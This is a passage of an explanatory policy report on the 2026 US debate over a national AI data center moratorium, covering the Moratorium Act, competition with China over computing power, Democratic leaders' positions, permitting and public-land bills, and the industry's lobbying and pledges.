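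Texas did return to the policy Trump preferred. Abbott lifted the pause after losing the election to the Democrat Gina Hinojosa, as Hawking (2026) reported in *Texas Lifts Short-Lived Data Center Moratorium* on 27 November. Hinojosa had predicted during the campaign that he would lift it. She has promised an immediate moratorium, to last until the legislature can pass protections, so builders may face a new pause soon after she takes office in January.

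### Would China catch up?

Trump never explained how a halt would help China, but there is a serious argument that it would, and many other opponents of a moratorium share it. The argument depends on four claims: that computing power drives progress in AI, that a halt would slow the growth of American computing power, that American companies could not make up the difference by building abroad, and that China would then close the gap.

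The claim about computing power is the easiest to accept. AI companies need chips to train new models, run the experiments that lead to better ones, and serve their customers. Some of the best evidence comes from Moonshot, one of China's leading AI developers. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, November 2026) cites unnamed sources who say Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses all access to Nvidia's chips in overseas data centers. Moonshot has an interest in making the American rules look harmful. Even by its own estimate, a chip shortage would slow it down but not stop it, because a developer with a fixed supply can still find better ways to use what it has. An American halt would presumably have a similar effect on American developers.

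How much a halt would slow the growth of American computing power depends on the details of the bill. A ban on new permits would take a while to have much effect, since companies could finish the data centers they had already started. The Moratorium Act would stop those projects too, so its effect would begin at once. After that, much would depend on what counts as "upgrading," which the bill doesn't define. If companies could put newer chips, which do more work with the same electricity, into existing buildings, computing power would keep growing, though more slowly. Otherwise, it would stay roughly at its level when the law took effect.

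The strongest point in favor of the opponents' argument is that the industry is growing so fast that even a fairly short halt would set a country far back. The research group Epoch AI, in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (October 2026), estimated that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grows about 2.5-fold a year. At that pace, the chips sold in any one year provide more computing power than all the chips sold before it. A country that stopped expanding for a year would miss more growth than it had achieved in its whole history.

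### What the export ban would do

Ordinarily, companies that couldn't build in the United States would try to build in Canada, Europe or the Persian Gulf. American developers could then rent or own computing power there, and China would gain much less from the halt. The United States would lose the construction jobs and some control over the sites, but its companies might keep their lead.

The Moratorium Act's export ban would close most of that route, because no other country seems to have the laws it requires. Supporters have two valid, if incomplete, arguments for the ban. Without it, the halt would just move data centers, along with their pollution and risks, to other countries. The ban would also keep American chips from China.

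But the ban would also make the opponents' third claim true by law, because American companies would be unable to expand at home and largely unable to expand elsewhere, while Chinese companies could keep installing Chinese chips. The ban would put less new pressure on China than on American allies, because Washington already restricts China's access to advanced chips and tightened those restrictions the week of the call. An ally such as Canada, which can now buy chips freely, could buy almost none, while China would lose only the chips that current rules still allow.

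The ban might not cover chips made abroad. Nvidia designs its chips in the United States but has most of them made in Taiwan, and a chip shipped from Taiwan to Norway never enters the United States. Some existing American export controls cover chips made abroad. If the Commerce Department applied the new ban the same way, few American-designed chips could legally go into new AI data centers anywhere. If it did not, American companies could keep building overseas, which would weaken both the ban and the argument that the halt would help China.

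### How long the halt lasts

China would start a long way behind the United States. Epoch AI's *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (November 2026) compared Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest AI data centers, with SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest in the world. Horinger had about 7 percent of Colossus 2's computing capacity. China has plenty of energy but lacks chips. Huawei makes far fewer than Nvidia does, and its best ones use electricity less efficiently.

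This is the supporters' best evidence. An American halt would not increase Huawei's capacity to make chips, so the growth of China's computing power would still depend on how quickly it could make them. But the comparison covers only two sites, and China could have more of its computing power spread across smaller centers.

The length of the halt matters because the US lead could disappear within a few years if only China were building. As a rough calculation, suppose that Colossus 2 stayed as it is and Horinger grew 2.5-fold a year, the worldwide growth rate for chip sales. Horinger would have about 18 percent of Colossus 2's capacity after one year and 44 percent after two, and would overtake it shortly before the end of the third. The worldwide rate largely reflects Nvidia's output, however, and Huawei may not be able to grow that fast, in which case the lead would last longer.

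A halt would slow American growth from the first day, but China would not catch up right away. After a one-year halt, American companies would probably still be ahead, though by a smaller margin than without it. They would also have to rehire construction crews and get back in line for electrical equipment, so the halt would set them back somewhat more than a year. If it lasted three or four years, the opponents' prediction that China would catch up would become quite plausible.

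The Moratorium Act has no end date. The halt would end when Congress passed the required laws, but Congress has failed for years to agree on much smaller measures. Supporters might answer that a halt would push Congress to act, and that Congress could lift it early. That may be true, but the pressure on Congress would come from the damage the halt was doing, including any ground lost to China. The sponsors can't easily argue both that the halt would be painful enough to force a deal and that it would do the country little harm.

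Supporters also reply that avoiding a disaster matters more than being first, because a country gains little by beating its rival to a badly controlled AI system that could do enormous damage to everyone. This is a serious answer to people who treat the race with China as a reason to reject any limit, as Trump often seemed to. Supporters can cite Altman, who wrote in September that "no amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness." But Altman was talking about how fast AI becomes more capable, and a company can hold back a dangerous model while still building data centers. He also asked for the government's help with "international coordination."

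The Moratorium Act has no obvious way to get that from China. The United States could use its lead to pause and negotiate, and a lead as large as the one Epoch measured would give it some time. But the bill doesn't tell the president to negotiate. Its only pressure on other countries is the threat of withholding hardware, and China already gets little of the best American hardware and is working to do without it. If China did not respond, the United States would have to end the halt without the laws the bill's sponsors wanted, or keep it and watch the American lead shrink.

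## Where did other Democrats stand?

Democrats will control both chambers from January, but their expected leaders have not taken up the November call. No reply from Hakeem Jeffries, Chuck Schumer or Frank Pallone has been found. Earlier statements, and some votes since, suggest that most Democrats wanted stricter rules for data centers but disagreed about whether construction should stop while Congress wrote them. Some backed a national halt, a few rejected one outright, and the leaders preferred to let companies keep building under conditions.

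### Pallone's threat

At a 24 June subcommittee meeting on data center bills, Rep. Frank Pallone, who is expected to chair the Energy and Commerce Committee, endorsed a halt until Congress could ensure that data centers "don't harm our nation's air, water, and power bills." In his New Jersey district, Asbury Park, Red Bank, Old Bridge and Sayreville had already sought their own moratoriums, and New Brunswick had stopped a proposed data center after residents organized against it, according to his office.

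Pallone's terms for lifting a halt were much easier to meet than the Moratorium Act's. They covered only data centers' effects on the environment and utility bills, so Congress could lift his halt without setting up a licensing system for AI products or deciding what to do about automation. A Democrat who agrees with Pallone doesn't necessarily support the Moratorium Act, which McGovern and the others were promoting in November.

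Even Ocasio-Cortez has sometimes described the goal in similar terms, although the bill would require much more. When she and Sanders announced it on 25 March, she said AI development could continue once companies provided their own energy, invested in infrastructure and refused to "free ride off of the American people," according to Fox News (2026).

By late July Pallone had softened his position. On 29 July, Siegel (2026) reported in *Pallone plots data center crackdown* that Pallone would first pursue "federal guardrails," meaning pollution rules, standards for where data centers can go, and protections for ratepayers. Pallone said a moratorium was a real possibility if Congress couldn't agree on those.

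Pallone said that he and Governor Hochul, who had just ordered the New York pause, were "kind of both saying the same thing." But in New York the pause comes before the rules. Developers of large data centers have to wait while officials consider new rules, so they have a reason to want the rules finished. Under Pallone's plan, they could keep building while Congress argued, so they would benefit from delay unless they believed he would carry out his threat.

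In the week of Trump's "backwards and poor" post, NOTUS reported that Pallone had not committed to pushing a moratorium if he became chairman. His preparations also pointed toward regulation. He was gathering the kind of detail a committee needs to write pollution rules but not to pass a moratorium, for which a bill already exists. Over four months his staff had met with Google, Microsoft, Anthropic, Meta, Oracle, Amazon and SpaceXAI to ask about energy use, environmental effects and dealings with local communities. Pallone considered SpaceXAI the least cooperative. On 28 July he wrote to its owner, Elon Musk, for records on emissions, power and water at the company's data centers in the Memphis area, where it had run gas turbines before seeking air pollution permits.

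McGovern told NOTUS in the same article that the leadership should at least give members "the opportunity to vote on the national moratorium." A vote would force Democrats who had campaigned on some kind of pause to say whether they wanted a national one, and it might show that few of them did.

### Conditions instead of a halt

Jeffries, who is in line to become speaker, has avoided saying clearly whether he supports a moratorium. Siegel and Portuondo reported that he told Politico on 30 June that it was "certainly not a position that I've articulated at this moment" and that he hadn't discussed it with Pallone. That isn't a rejection, and "at this moment" leaves him room to support a moratorium later.

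In early September Jeffries said that Americans "want some restraint" so that electricity and water bills would rise more slowly. He also criticized two Republicans in competitive districts, David Valadao of California and Mike Lawler of New York, for voting to "unleash data centers." His office declined to tell NOTUS what his policy was. This vagueness helped Democrats during the campaign because they could promise a pause in one district and construction jobs in another. Jeffries will find it harder to stay vague once he has to decide which bills reach the floor.

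On 14 July, Schumer, the party's leader in the Senate, told union leaders that Senate Democrats expected data centers to bear a fair share of the costs and benefit the areas around them. "We have not said, 'Don't build data centers,'" he added, according to Siegel's report.

Schumer was still asking for conditions in September, when he led the opposition to the Ratepayer Protection Act. He called the bill "toothless" and said his party wanted to "make it mandatory for data centers to cover their own costs, by law," according to Roll Call's *Voluntary ratepayer protection bill blocked in Senate again* (2026). Senator Peter Welch of Vermont had been the only Democrat to support the bill a week earlier, but changed his mind before the vote. Davidson's *Democrats gear up to tank data center legislation* (2026) quotes him as saying, "This bill doesn't do anything." Four Democrats voted to take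 it up anyway: Maggie Hassan of New Hampshire, Amy Klobuchar of Minnesota, and Jon Ossoff and Raphael Warnock of Georgia.

Some of the alternatives were much stricter. *How Democrats could unleash sweeping data center crackdown* (Edwards, 2026) described two of them on 12 November. The GRID Savings Act would make data centers that need at least 150 megawatts pay the associated grid costs. The GRID Act, which has support from both parties, would stop new facilities that need at least 20 megawatts from connecting to the grid. Developers could still build, but only with their own power supply. Where that is impractical, the effect would be close to a moratorium, so the distinction between setting conditions and halting construction is less clear than the leaders' statements suggest.

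Democratic governors have mostly sought conditions for data centers too. Mikie Sherrill of New Jersey, a former member of the House, announced guardrails meant to control costs, and Abigail Spanberger of Virginia announced a framework for holding projects more accountable. Virginia is a major center of the industry, so its rules may matter more than most. Tim Profeta, an energy policy expert at Duke University, told Edwards that these policies suggested new Democratic leaders would look for "pathways that enable responsible development," though he wouldn't be surprised if they paused construction first.

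Hochul had already done that in New York, and Gina Hinojosa has promised to do it in Texas. Both pauses are meant to give a state time to set its own rules, so they are closer to Sherrill's and Spanberger's policies than to the Moratorium Act.

Rep. Becca Balint, a progressive from Sanders's home state of Vermont, had not chosen a side by early September. She told NOTUS that there were "competing interests" to weigh and that voters were saying "we need to take a beat." Taking a beat could mean a halt, but Balint also wanted a "thoughtfully rolled out plan," and the Moratorium Act would take effect the day it became law.

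### Democrats who rejected a halt

Kathy Castor of Florida is the top Democrat on the energy subcommittee of Pallone's committee. In late June she said she understood why Pallone supported a moratorium, since local governments in his district kept sending him resolutions against data centers. "But I don't think you can say, 'We're going to just stop everything now,'" she told Siegel and Portuondo. NOTUS still listed her as an opponent of a moratorium in early September.

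Castor preferred to make data centers pay for the equipment they need, so she cosponsored the Ratepayer Protection Act. Pallone also wanted much tougher rules on pollution and siting. If both keep their current roles when Democrats take control of the House, the two members with the most influence over its data center energy legislation will disagree about a moratorium, though they may agree on much about costs.

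Senator John Fetterman of Pennsylvania objected much more strongly. In March, when Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez announced their bill, he wrote that "a moratorium is China First" and that America could adopt guardrails without letting China win at AI. He also agreed with Interior Secretary Doug Burgum that a moratorium would be waving a "surrender flag" to China, according to Fortune (2026). Trump made the same argument at greater length, and its strength also depends on how long the halt would last. But Fetterman's support for guardrails put him closer to Schumer than to Trump, who in September dismissed the need for general rules on AI.

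### Construction jobs

A halt would be awkward for Democrats partly because of organized labor. Schumer had good reason to assure the union leaders he addressed in July that the party had not turned against building. The Moratorium Act would stop half-finished projects as well as new ones, so some electricians, pipefitters and ironworkers would lose work the day it took effect.

The bill would require union jobs at data centers built after the halt. That would help the building trades a lot if construction resumed quickly, but much less if Congress took several years to agree on AI legislation. Jobs at any one site are temporary, but a steady supply of new sites can keep the same crew employed for years, and a national halt would cut off that supply.

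Other unions, such as those of office workers or truck drivers, might care more about the bill's demand for policies against job displacement than about who builds the data centers. Labor therefore has reasons both to support and to oppose the bill, but the construction jobs would disappear at once, while the protections against automation would have to wait for laws that Congress hasn't written.

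### The permitting bill

Two days after the press conference, Senate Democrats had to vote on the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act, which is meant to speed up federal approval of power plants, transmission lines and other infrastructure. The bill resembles the permitting reform that Guthrie had asked for in May and that Food & Water Watch opposed.

Democrats Martin Heinrich of New Mexico and Sheldon Whitehouse of Rhode Island had introduced the bill in September with two Republicans. The Senate passed it 62 to 33 on 19 November. Schumer and 14 other Democrats voted for it, according to *What BAAJA bill means for data centers* (Edwards, 2026). Josh Hawley, who had recently proposed a moratorium, was one of only two Republicans to vote against it.

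The bill would also direct federal regulators to make large data centers pay for their electricity and for the grid upgrades needed to serve them. Schumer had found this kind of requirement missing from the earlier Ratepayer Protection Act, which only asked states to consider making data centers pay. States could use the money to lower rates for existing customers. Heinrich's office, citing the consultancy Grid Strategies, said data centers could contribute about $55 billion toward transmission over ten years, roughly $35 billion more than under current policy.

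The estimate comes from the bill's sponsor and covers only transmission, which is one part of the cost of electricity. It also presumably assumes that companies will build many data centers, since those companies would be paying. Heinrich, then, saw data center growth as something that could help pay for the grid under the right rules, while the speakers on 17 November saw that growth as the problem.

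The House passed the bill on 1 December by 249 votes to 176. *House Passes Permitting Bill With Support From 46 Democrats* (Williams, 2026) reported that Democratic leaders, civil rights groups and environmental groups opposed it because it would weaken federal environmental protections. Schumer and the House Democratic leaders were therefore on opposite sides of the most important vote on data centers since the election.

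The vote is a poor measure of support for a moratorium. A Democrat could vote no to protect environmental reviews and still want companies to keep building data centers. A yes vote is better evidence of a member's position, because a member who wanted to stop data centers would probably not help them get power sooner. Blum (2026), in *Congress approves milestone legislation to super charge data center growth*, called the result a major boost for the AI boom.

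After the election, Trump warned that without the bill "China will take any Data Center that we don't want." On 20 November, the day after the Senate vote, he said, "We are going to fight very hard for the data centers." Symons (2026) quoted both remarks in *The BAAJA Data Center Trap* to try to persuade House Democrats to vote no.

### Data centers on public land

Other Democrats were working on narrower measures. On the morning of the press conference, Olalde (2026) reported in *Democrats in Washington Move to Ban Data Centers on Public Lands*, an article for the investigative newsroom ProPublica, that a dozen Democrats in Congress wanted to limit or ban data centers on public land, or to investigate whether the Trump administration stood to profit from them. Senator Catherine Cortez Masto of Nevada wrote that public lands "aren't a piggy bank for Trump's powerful friends." Her office said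 she was working on a bill to regulate data centers on public land, which might or might not include a ban.

Reports about Burgum, who oversees most federal land and has led the administration's effort to open it to data centers, prompted these moves. On 6 November, Olalde (2026) reported in *Trump Official Who Wants Data Centers on Public Lands* that much of Burgum's wealth is in Arthur Ventures, an investment firm he helped found, and that between $18.1 million and $64.4 million of it is invested in AI companies.

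The range is so wide because officials can report the value of their investments in broad bands. The figures also depend on what counts as an AI company. Save Our Parks, which campaigns for public lands, classified the companies by their marketing, and many software companies now advertise AI. Burgum said that his ethics were "clean as a whistle," that he had invested in software companies before they turned to AI, and that he didn't know all their names. He could still gain from those investments now. It is less clear how much he would gain from a data center on public land, since a company that sells AI software benefits only indirectly when someone else builds one.

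Democrats had been objecting to the policy long before these reports. On 26 June the Bureau of Land Management, the Interior Department agency that manages much of the West's public land, allowed a solar company to build a data center on a federal site in Nevada, next to city land considered earlier for the project. It was the first data center the bureau had approved on its land, according to 5 Calls' campaign page *Ban AI Data Centers on Public Lands*. In a July letter about the Boulder City project, Titus (2026), a Nevada Democrat in the House, accused the bureau of working to "quietly greenlight" it and asked what public consultation there had been.

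A month after the approval, Rashida Tlaib of Michigan introduced a bill to ban large AI data centers on all federal land, including military bases. The ban would be permanent, and owners would have to remove existing centers and clean up the sites (Office of Rep. Rashida Tlaib, *Rep. Tlaib introduces a bill to ban AI data centers*, 2026). In September, Jared Huffman of California accused Trump of "selling out America's public lands to the richest corporations" (Walker, *Democrats Demand Answers on Trump Plan to Build Data Centers*, 2026).

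Tlaib's bill is stricter than the Moratorium Act on the land it covers, but it excludes private land, where most of the industry builds. It would mainly affect future projects. A federal study identified 91.3 million acres of public land that might suit data centers, an area nearly the size of Montana, and Symons counted 35 applications to build on public land by late November.

A ban limited to federal land could attract Democrats who reject a national halt. Many skeptics of a moratorium favor local control, but towns generally can't use zoning to stop a project on federal land. The ban would also leave private landowners free to make their own deals.

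Even so, it did not get a vote in November. Senators Ron Wyden and Jeff Merkley of Oregon wanted to amend the permitting bill to keep data centers off public lands, but its four sponsors, including Heinrich and Whitehouse, blocked all amendments, according to Symons. Sponsors of a fragile compromise often do this, because one popular change can lose them votes elsewhere. The decision means Heinrich and Whitehouse thought a ban was less important than passing the bill, though it doesn't prove they wanted data centers on public land.

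### What had voters asked for?

Activists say that voters asked for a halt and that Democratic leaders haven't listened. Mitch Jones of Food & Water Watch told NOTUS in early September that the leadership "hasn't really come to terms" with the movement against data centers, and that "squishy or milquetoast" policies would bring an immediate backlash from the party's base. In March, Ocasio-Cortez had urged Democrats to refuse money from the AI industry, saying that those who took it would lose the public's trust.

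The election results gave activists some support. A Newsweek analysis found that the lawmakers who had most strongly supported faster data center construction were the most likely to lose, according to Edwards's article of 12 November. But many of those lawmakers were presumably Republicans, who had a terrible year. Isolating the effect of data centers would require comparing candidates of the same party in similar districts.

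Skeptics say voters wanted lower bills and a say over what gets built near them. This explanation fits the local ballot measures at least as well, since a town that votes to restrict data centers is using local control. In Pallone's district, for example, several towns sought moratoriums and one stopped a project, all without help from Congress.

Under local control, a town can keep a noisy data center off its own land, but one in the next county can still raise the town's electricity bills, since the two may share a grid. Activists can fairly say that this calls for national action, but that action doesn't have to be a halt. If Congress made data centers pay the full cost of the power and equipment they need, a town could refuse one without having to help pay for its neighbor's. Much of the dispute is therefore about whether cost rules would work, and how soon.

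Symons thinks Democrats shouldn't wait and see. He argued on 23 November that Republicans would use anger at data centers against them in 2028, and that voting for the permitting bill would make this easier. He quoted Kevin Roberts, the president of the conservative Heritage Foundation, who told Republicans on 11 November that they had made an "underappreciated mistake" on the issue and that the left had done "a brilliant job" of taking it from them.

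Roberts's remarks make the danger plausible. But nearly every Senate Republican voted for the same bill, so a Republican who ran against data centers in 2028 would be running against the party's record. An outsider who had never served in Congress could do that more easily. Democrats who supported the bill would then need to show that it had held down electricity bills. Two years may be too short for that, because regulators have to write the new rules and utilities have to build the lines before customers see much difference.

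## How did the AI and data center industry answer?

No news reports have turned up that show an AI company, data center developer or trade group replying to the November call, or that link the call to a change in share prices. Individual companies may have replied elsewhere. The industry had already responded to the Moratorium Act in March, the New York pause in July and the election results in early November. It opposed a halt throughout, though by November it was also offering concessions.

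### The case against the bill

The Data Center Coalition, the industry's largest trade association, opposed the Moratorium Act before Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez announced it on 25 March. Cy McNeill, its senior director of federal affairs, said a moratorium would limit internet capacity, slow critical services, raise costs for families and small businesses, and "eliminate hundreds of thousands of high-wage jobs," according to the Washington Examiner's *Bernie Sanders and AOC announce bill placing moratorium on AI data centers*.

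The warning about internet capacity has some merit, because the bill would also restrict the growth of ordinary cloud services. But services would suffer only as demand outgrew the existing data centers, and most of the people who operate those centers would keep their jobs.

The bill cites fears about AI's dangers, household costs and jobs. In *The Sanders-AOC Data Center Moratorium Doesn't Add Up*, the Center for Data Innovation, a technology policy think tank, argued that none of these, "pursued in good faith, lead to halting data center construction" (Omaar, 2026). This is a fair criticism of the bill as safety policy, because halting construction is an indirect way to make AI products safer, but the sponsors could answer that the halt is a bargaining tool.

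Omaar also accused the sponsors of choosing the moratorium and then looking for reasons. That is hard to prove, but an environmental group started the campaign for a national halt, and the bill that followed five months later is almost entirely about AI.

After the election, the Data Center Coalition sounded more resigned. Its representative Dan Diorio acknowledged that many of the winners had promised moratoriums. "We should expect them to want to deliver on those promises," he said in *Data centers took a beating in the midterm elections* (2026), a 6 November Associated Press report carried by ABC News. But he said there would be "real world consequences." Towns could miss out on tax revenue or payments from technology companies, and the country could lose investment in manufacturing. The coalition also said developers needed to keep trying to build trust with officials and communities.

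Diorio's argument suited the new situation better than McNeill's because local opposition had become the industry's main political problem, and a town is more likely to care about its own budget than about national internet capacity. But a town can weigh the lost revenue only if it knows how much a data center would bring in.

### Jobs and tax revenue

In March, McNeill said that American data centers supported 4.7 million jobs and generated $162 billion in tax revenue in 2023. The jobs figure is about 3 percent of all U.S. jobs, so it must include many people who don't work in data centers. Industry studies of this kind usually add the jobs at suppliers and at the shops and restaurants where workers spend their wages. That is a legitimate way to measure an industry's reach, but many of those people would have other work if the industry were smaller.

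The tax figure is about $34,000 per supported job. Much of that is probably ordinary tax on wages and business activity, which other industries would also generate. Both figures cover data centers that were running or under construction in 2023. The Moratorium Act would leave the finished ones open, so the figures are a poor guide to the jobs and tax revenue that would be lost under a halt.

The jobs most clearly at risk are in construction. On the morning of the November call, before the press conference, Gioino (2026) wrote in *Voters want relief from rising power bills* that building trades unions saw data centers as "a jobs bonanza." If a project employed 4,000 builders for three years, for example, it would provide 12,000 years of work, which a permanent staff of 500 would take 24 years to match.

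The permanent jobs look less impressive beside the tax breaks that some states offer. OpenAI plans a $15 billion data center in Port Washington, Wisconsin, according to *AI Money Floods State Fights Over Data Centers* (Moore, 2026), and Wisconsin exempts data center operators and developers from its 5 percent sales tax. If $10 billion of the cost went to chips, other equipment and materials that the state would otherwise have taxed, the exemption would be worth $500 million. That would be $1 million per permanent job if the site had 500 permanent employees, or $500,000 if it had 1,000.

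The spending split and staffing levels are assumptions, not OpenAI's figures, but the cost per job is high even with the larger staff. An employee who paid $5,000 a year in state income tax would take 100 years to make up $500,000. If the exemption also covered replacement equipment, the cost would rise each time the company installed new chips, which AI companies do every few years.

The industry has a good reply to this calculation. Wisconsin loses $500 million only if OpenAI would have built there without the exemption. If the company would otherwise have gone to another state, Wisconsin gave up money it would never have collected, and it gained the construction work. Port Washington may also collect property tax or negotiate its own payments, so the city could benefit from a project even if the state lost money.

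That reply is weaker for the country as a whole. When states outbid one another for a project that some state would get anyway, the company gains at taxpayers' expense. The Moratorium Act addresses this by requiring that data centers built after the halt receive no government subsidy. A state can also withdraw its tax break without stopping construction. Wisconsin's governor-elect, Democrat David Crowley, supports abolishing his state's exemption. A state that does so alone may lose projects to its neighbors, though perhaps fewer now that data centers are unpopular in many of those states too.

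Diorio's point about manufacturing is true of some equipment but less true of chips, which are the most expensive kind and account for much of the cost of an AI data center. American factories that make cooling systems or electrical equipment would lose orders in a halt, but Nvidia has most of its chips made in Taiwan.

McNeill's claim about costs to families and businesses also has some basis. Dorsey and Wagoner (2026) argued in a 20 July opinion article, *Slowing data center construction signals the need for pro-growth reforms*, that a shortage of data centers could raise the price of AI, cloud computing and financial services. Prices usually rise when demand grows and supply can't. Under a halt, a household might pay more for online services but less for electricity. Which effect would be larger depends heavily on how much data centers add to electricity bills.

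Dorsey and Wagoner also cited a Bloomberg report that developers had canceled or delayed half of all data center construction plans at the start of 2026. They blamed this partly on local moratoriums, but also on tax code changes and trouble connecting to the grid. If so, a national halt would prevent less construction than the industry's plans suggest, because some of the projects would have been delayed or canceled anyway.

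### The New York pause

The industry's response to the New York pause is the best-documented example of how it reacts to a halt. Governor Hochul's order of 14 July covers projects that need more than 50 megawatts. At the time, data centers and other large electricity users in the state were seeking grid connections for more than 12,000 megawatts, according to Data Center Watch's *New York's Moratorium Marks a New Phase in Data Center Politics* (2026). That equals 240 projects of 50 megawatts each, though developers often apply for connections that they never use.

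The industry's lobbyists worried less about those projects than about what other governors might do. "The real worry in the industry isn't New York specifically, it is the precedent," Joseph Hoefer of the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy told Long and Webb. He said that if a state that large could pause permits, developers had to assume it could happen anywhere. Caleb Max, the chief executive of the National Artificial Intelligence Association, criticized the industry itself, warning that things would "get a lot worse" unless it recognized the problem and started solving it.

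Sanders, on the other side of the debate, similarly said that a moratorium was entering the mainstream, months after people had dismissed it as a "radical idea."

By mid-July, lawmakers in 15 states had introduced moratorium bills, but only those in Maine and New York had reached a governor, and neither governor had signed one. In New York, Hochul instead issued an executive order, which was an important precedent partly because it showed that a governor could halt construction without waiting for the legislature to finish a bill. The industry therefore had to worry about governors' races as well as hundreds of state bills.

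The lobbyists' fear was well founded. Even Texas, a Republican state the industry had considered friendly, soon paused new grid connections while it carried out an audit. Of the 34 candidates elected governor in November, 12 supported bans or moratoriums, according to a Data Center Watch count reported by ABC News. *The Data Center Debate Coming to Your Statehouse*, an event notice from a campaign group called the Data Center Working Group, gives a count of nine governors or governors-elect who have promised or imposed a pause. The counts differ at least partly because the first required only support for a moratorium, not a promise to impose one.

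The order's effect on projects in New York is less clear. No reports have turned up of a particular project moving or shutting down because of it, and the one-year pause may only have delayed some projects. Hochul's wider plans could affect developers for longer than the pause. Data Center Watch noted that those plans included making very large data centers contribute to grid upgrades and reconsidering tax incentives.

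Dorsey and Wagoner predicted that moratoriums would drive projects to states with more predictable rules, "such as Texas and Florida." Texas turned out to be less predictable than they thought, but their general point is still sound. Gioino likewise wrote that moratoriums might have little overall effect because blocked projects could move to more welcoming places.

But some supporters of a national halt use the same observation to argue for one. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, describes a project that met opposition in Memphis and moved across the state line into Mississippi. According to the institute's *Enact a Federal Moratorium on New Data Centers*, people in Memphis still shared air and water with the project but could no longer influence the decision through their city or state government. Tennessee would also have lost any tax revenue to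 Mississippi.

Opponents of a national halt contradict themselves if they argue both that it would achieve nothing because projects would move elsewhere and that it would destroy jobs because projects couldn't move.

The AI Now Institute calls for a "time-bound" moratorium that would give state and local governments time to write rules. It lists the Moratorium Act as a strong example, but the Act has no end date. New York's one-year order is much closer to what the institute describes.

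### Advertising and elections

The industry had been trying to change public opinion for years before the November call. Since 2024, the Data Center Coalition has set up advocacy groups in eight states under names such as Virginia Connects and Texas Connects. Their advertisements promise well-paid jobs and answer local opponents. Moore reported on 3 September that the advertisements in Virginia, Texas, Pennsylvania, Georgia and North Carolina had received nearly 54 million views on YouTube.

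A YouTube view of an advertisement may mean only that someone was waiting for another video to start. Public opinion remained strongly against the industry. In a March Gallup poll, 71 percent of Americans opposed a data center in their area and 53 percent opposed a nuclear plant, according to Gioino. The advertisements didn't win most people over, though they may have prevented even worse results.

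The industry's allies then put much more money into the midterm campaign. On 31 August, Build American AI announced a campaign of advertising and local organizing in favor of data centers. *AI advocacy group launches data center push in battleground states* (Curi, 2026) described it as supporters "punching back." The group said it had $50 million and would start in Kansas, Ohio and Wisconsin.

Build American AI is a "dark money" group, which doesn't have to name its donors. Moore traced it to the technology investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz and to OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna. Earlier in the year, the group had spent more than half a million dollars to acquire a list of followers. The list is weak evidence of spontaneous support, especially compared with the signatures that residents in places such as Daviess County were collecting themselves, though it doesn't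 prove that the group's supporters were insincere.

Build American AI is allied with Leading the Future, a super PAC (a political group that can spend unlimited sums on elections if it doesn't coordinate with candidates). By early September, two months before the election, Leading the Future had spent more than $28 million through its affiliates on congressional candidates who shared its views on AI regulation. The final total was presumably higher. Build American AI also planned another super PAC, Building the Future, to support both state and federal candidates.

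The results in two of the three target states were bad for the industry. In Ohio, Sherrod Brown won the Senate seat after calling Jon Husted "the face of data centers," and Democrats also won the governorship. In Wisconsin, Crowley began the race for governor opposed to any moratorium. According to ABC News, he came to support one under pressure from his Republican opponent to take a harder line.

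Crowley's first comments after winning were somewhat milder. On 5 November he said he was considering rules on disclosing water and energy use, on community support for projects and on protecting households from the costs. Industry groups could accept at least some of these rules more easily than a halt.

Nearly all the local ballot measures went against the industry too. The campaign may still have had some effect, since nobody knows how those votes would have gone without it. The Associated Press noted that data centers were not among the top issues for most voters.

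The industry's side was probably outspent on television advertisements about data centers. The advertising tracker AdImpact estimated that candidates and groups spent more than $380 million on television advertisements that mentioned data centers, with Democrats outspending Republicans by more than three to one. Even if Build American AI had put its whole $50 million into such advertisements, it would have paid for only about an eighth of them. Not every Democratic advertisement attacked data centers, but candidates had little reason to praise them on television in 2026.

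AI companies didn't all support the same candidates. Candidates funded by Anthropic had mixed results, according to *We Won A Battle In The Data Center War* (Lansing, 2026), a commentary published two days after the vote. The winners among them included Scott Wiener of San Francisco, who had written AI safety legislation in the California Senate. A company can want stricter rules for AI models and still need more data centers, so an AI company's election spending did not necessarily go toward opposing a moratorium.

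### New alliances and promises

By the fall, parts of the industry were looking for support beyond their usual allies. On 28 September, the American Infrastructure Alliance (2026) introduced itself as the first nationwide coalition of labor and business for data center growth. *AI giants, unions join forces for data center fight* (Nichols, 2026) reports that the alliance aimed to work with governments on "standards and guardrails" for data centers. Its founders included OpenAI, the investment firm Blackstone and the Japanese investor SoftBank, and its first task was to stop states from blocking AI data centers, according to *OpenAI, Blackstone, Softbank form US data center lobbying group* (Cawley, 2026).

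Those aims are compatible, since a state that trusts its rules has less reason to ban data centers. The unions could also help the industry more than advertising did. Democrats who ignore a technology company's warning about jobs may listen when electricians or pipefitters repeat it, and the new majorities in Congress will depend partly on union support.

On 5 November, two days after the election, OpenAI published *Setting a new standard for responsible AI infrastructure*, which introduced a National Community Compact, with commitments to the places where the company builds, and a policy blueprint for governments. The company promised to protect local resources and report on its data centers' effects. According to Moon (2026), in *OpenAI says it will protect local resources and report on the impact*, OpenAI said it had been preparing the pledges before the vote. That is plausible, because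 such a plan would be hard to write in two days, but the company could still choose when to publish it.

OpenAI also began calling its data centers "compute campuses," Combs (2026) reported the next day in *OpenAI announces data centre community compact after political earthquake*. The new name is unlikely to reassure people who live beside one. OpenAI's promises matter more, particularly its promise to report on local effects, because residents have often complained of secrecy. But a company that reports voluntarily can choose what to measure and stop reporting when the figures look bad. Congress could require such reports without halting construction.

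OpenAI wrote that host communities should have "a clear say" in these projects. The Moratorium Act would go further, requiring that communities have the power to approve or reject a data center before construction could resume. A say is weaker than that power because a company can consult a town and still build over its objections. OpenAI also belongs to a group formed to stop states from blocking data centers, which gives residents some reason to doubt that it meant they should have a veto.

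OpenAI asked lawmakers for "clear rules for how the industry builds," a position closer to Schumer's than to Trump's. Other parts of the industry had been less receptive when Congress tried to write such rules, and data center lobbyists had turned against even the mild Ratepayer Protection Act. Lawmakers would need to know which rules the companies would accept before they could treat OpenAI's request as a real alternative to a moratorium.

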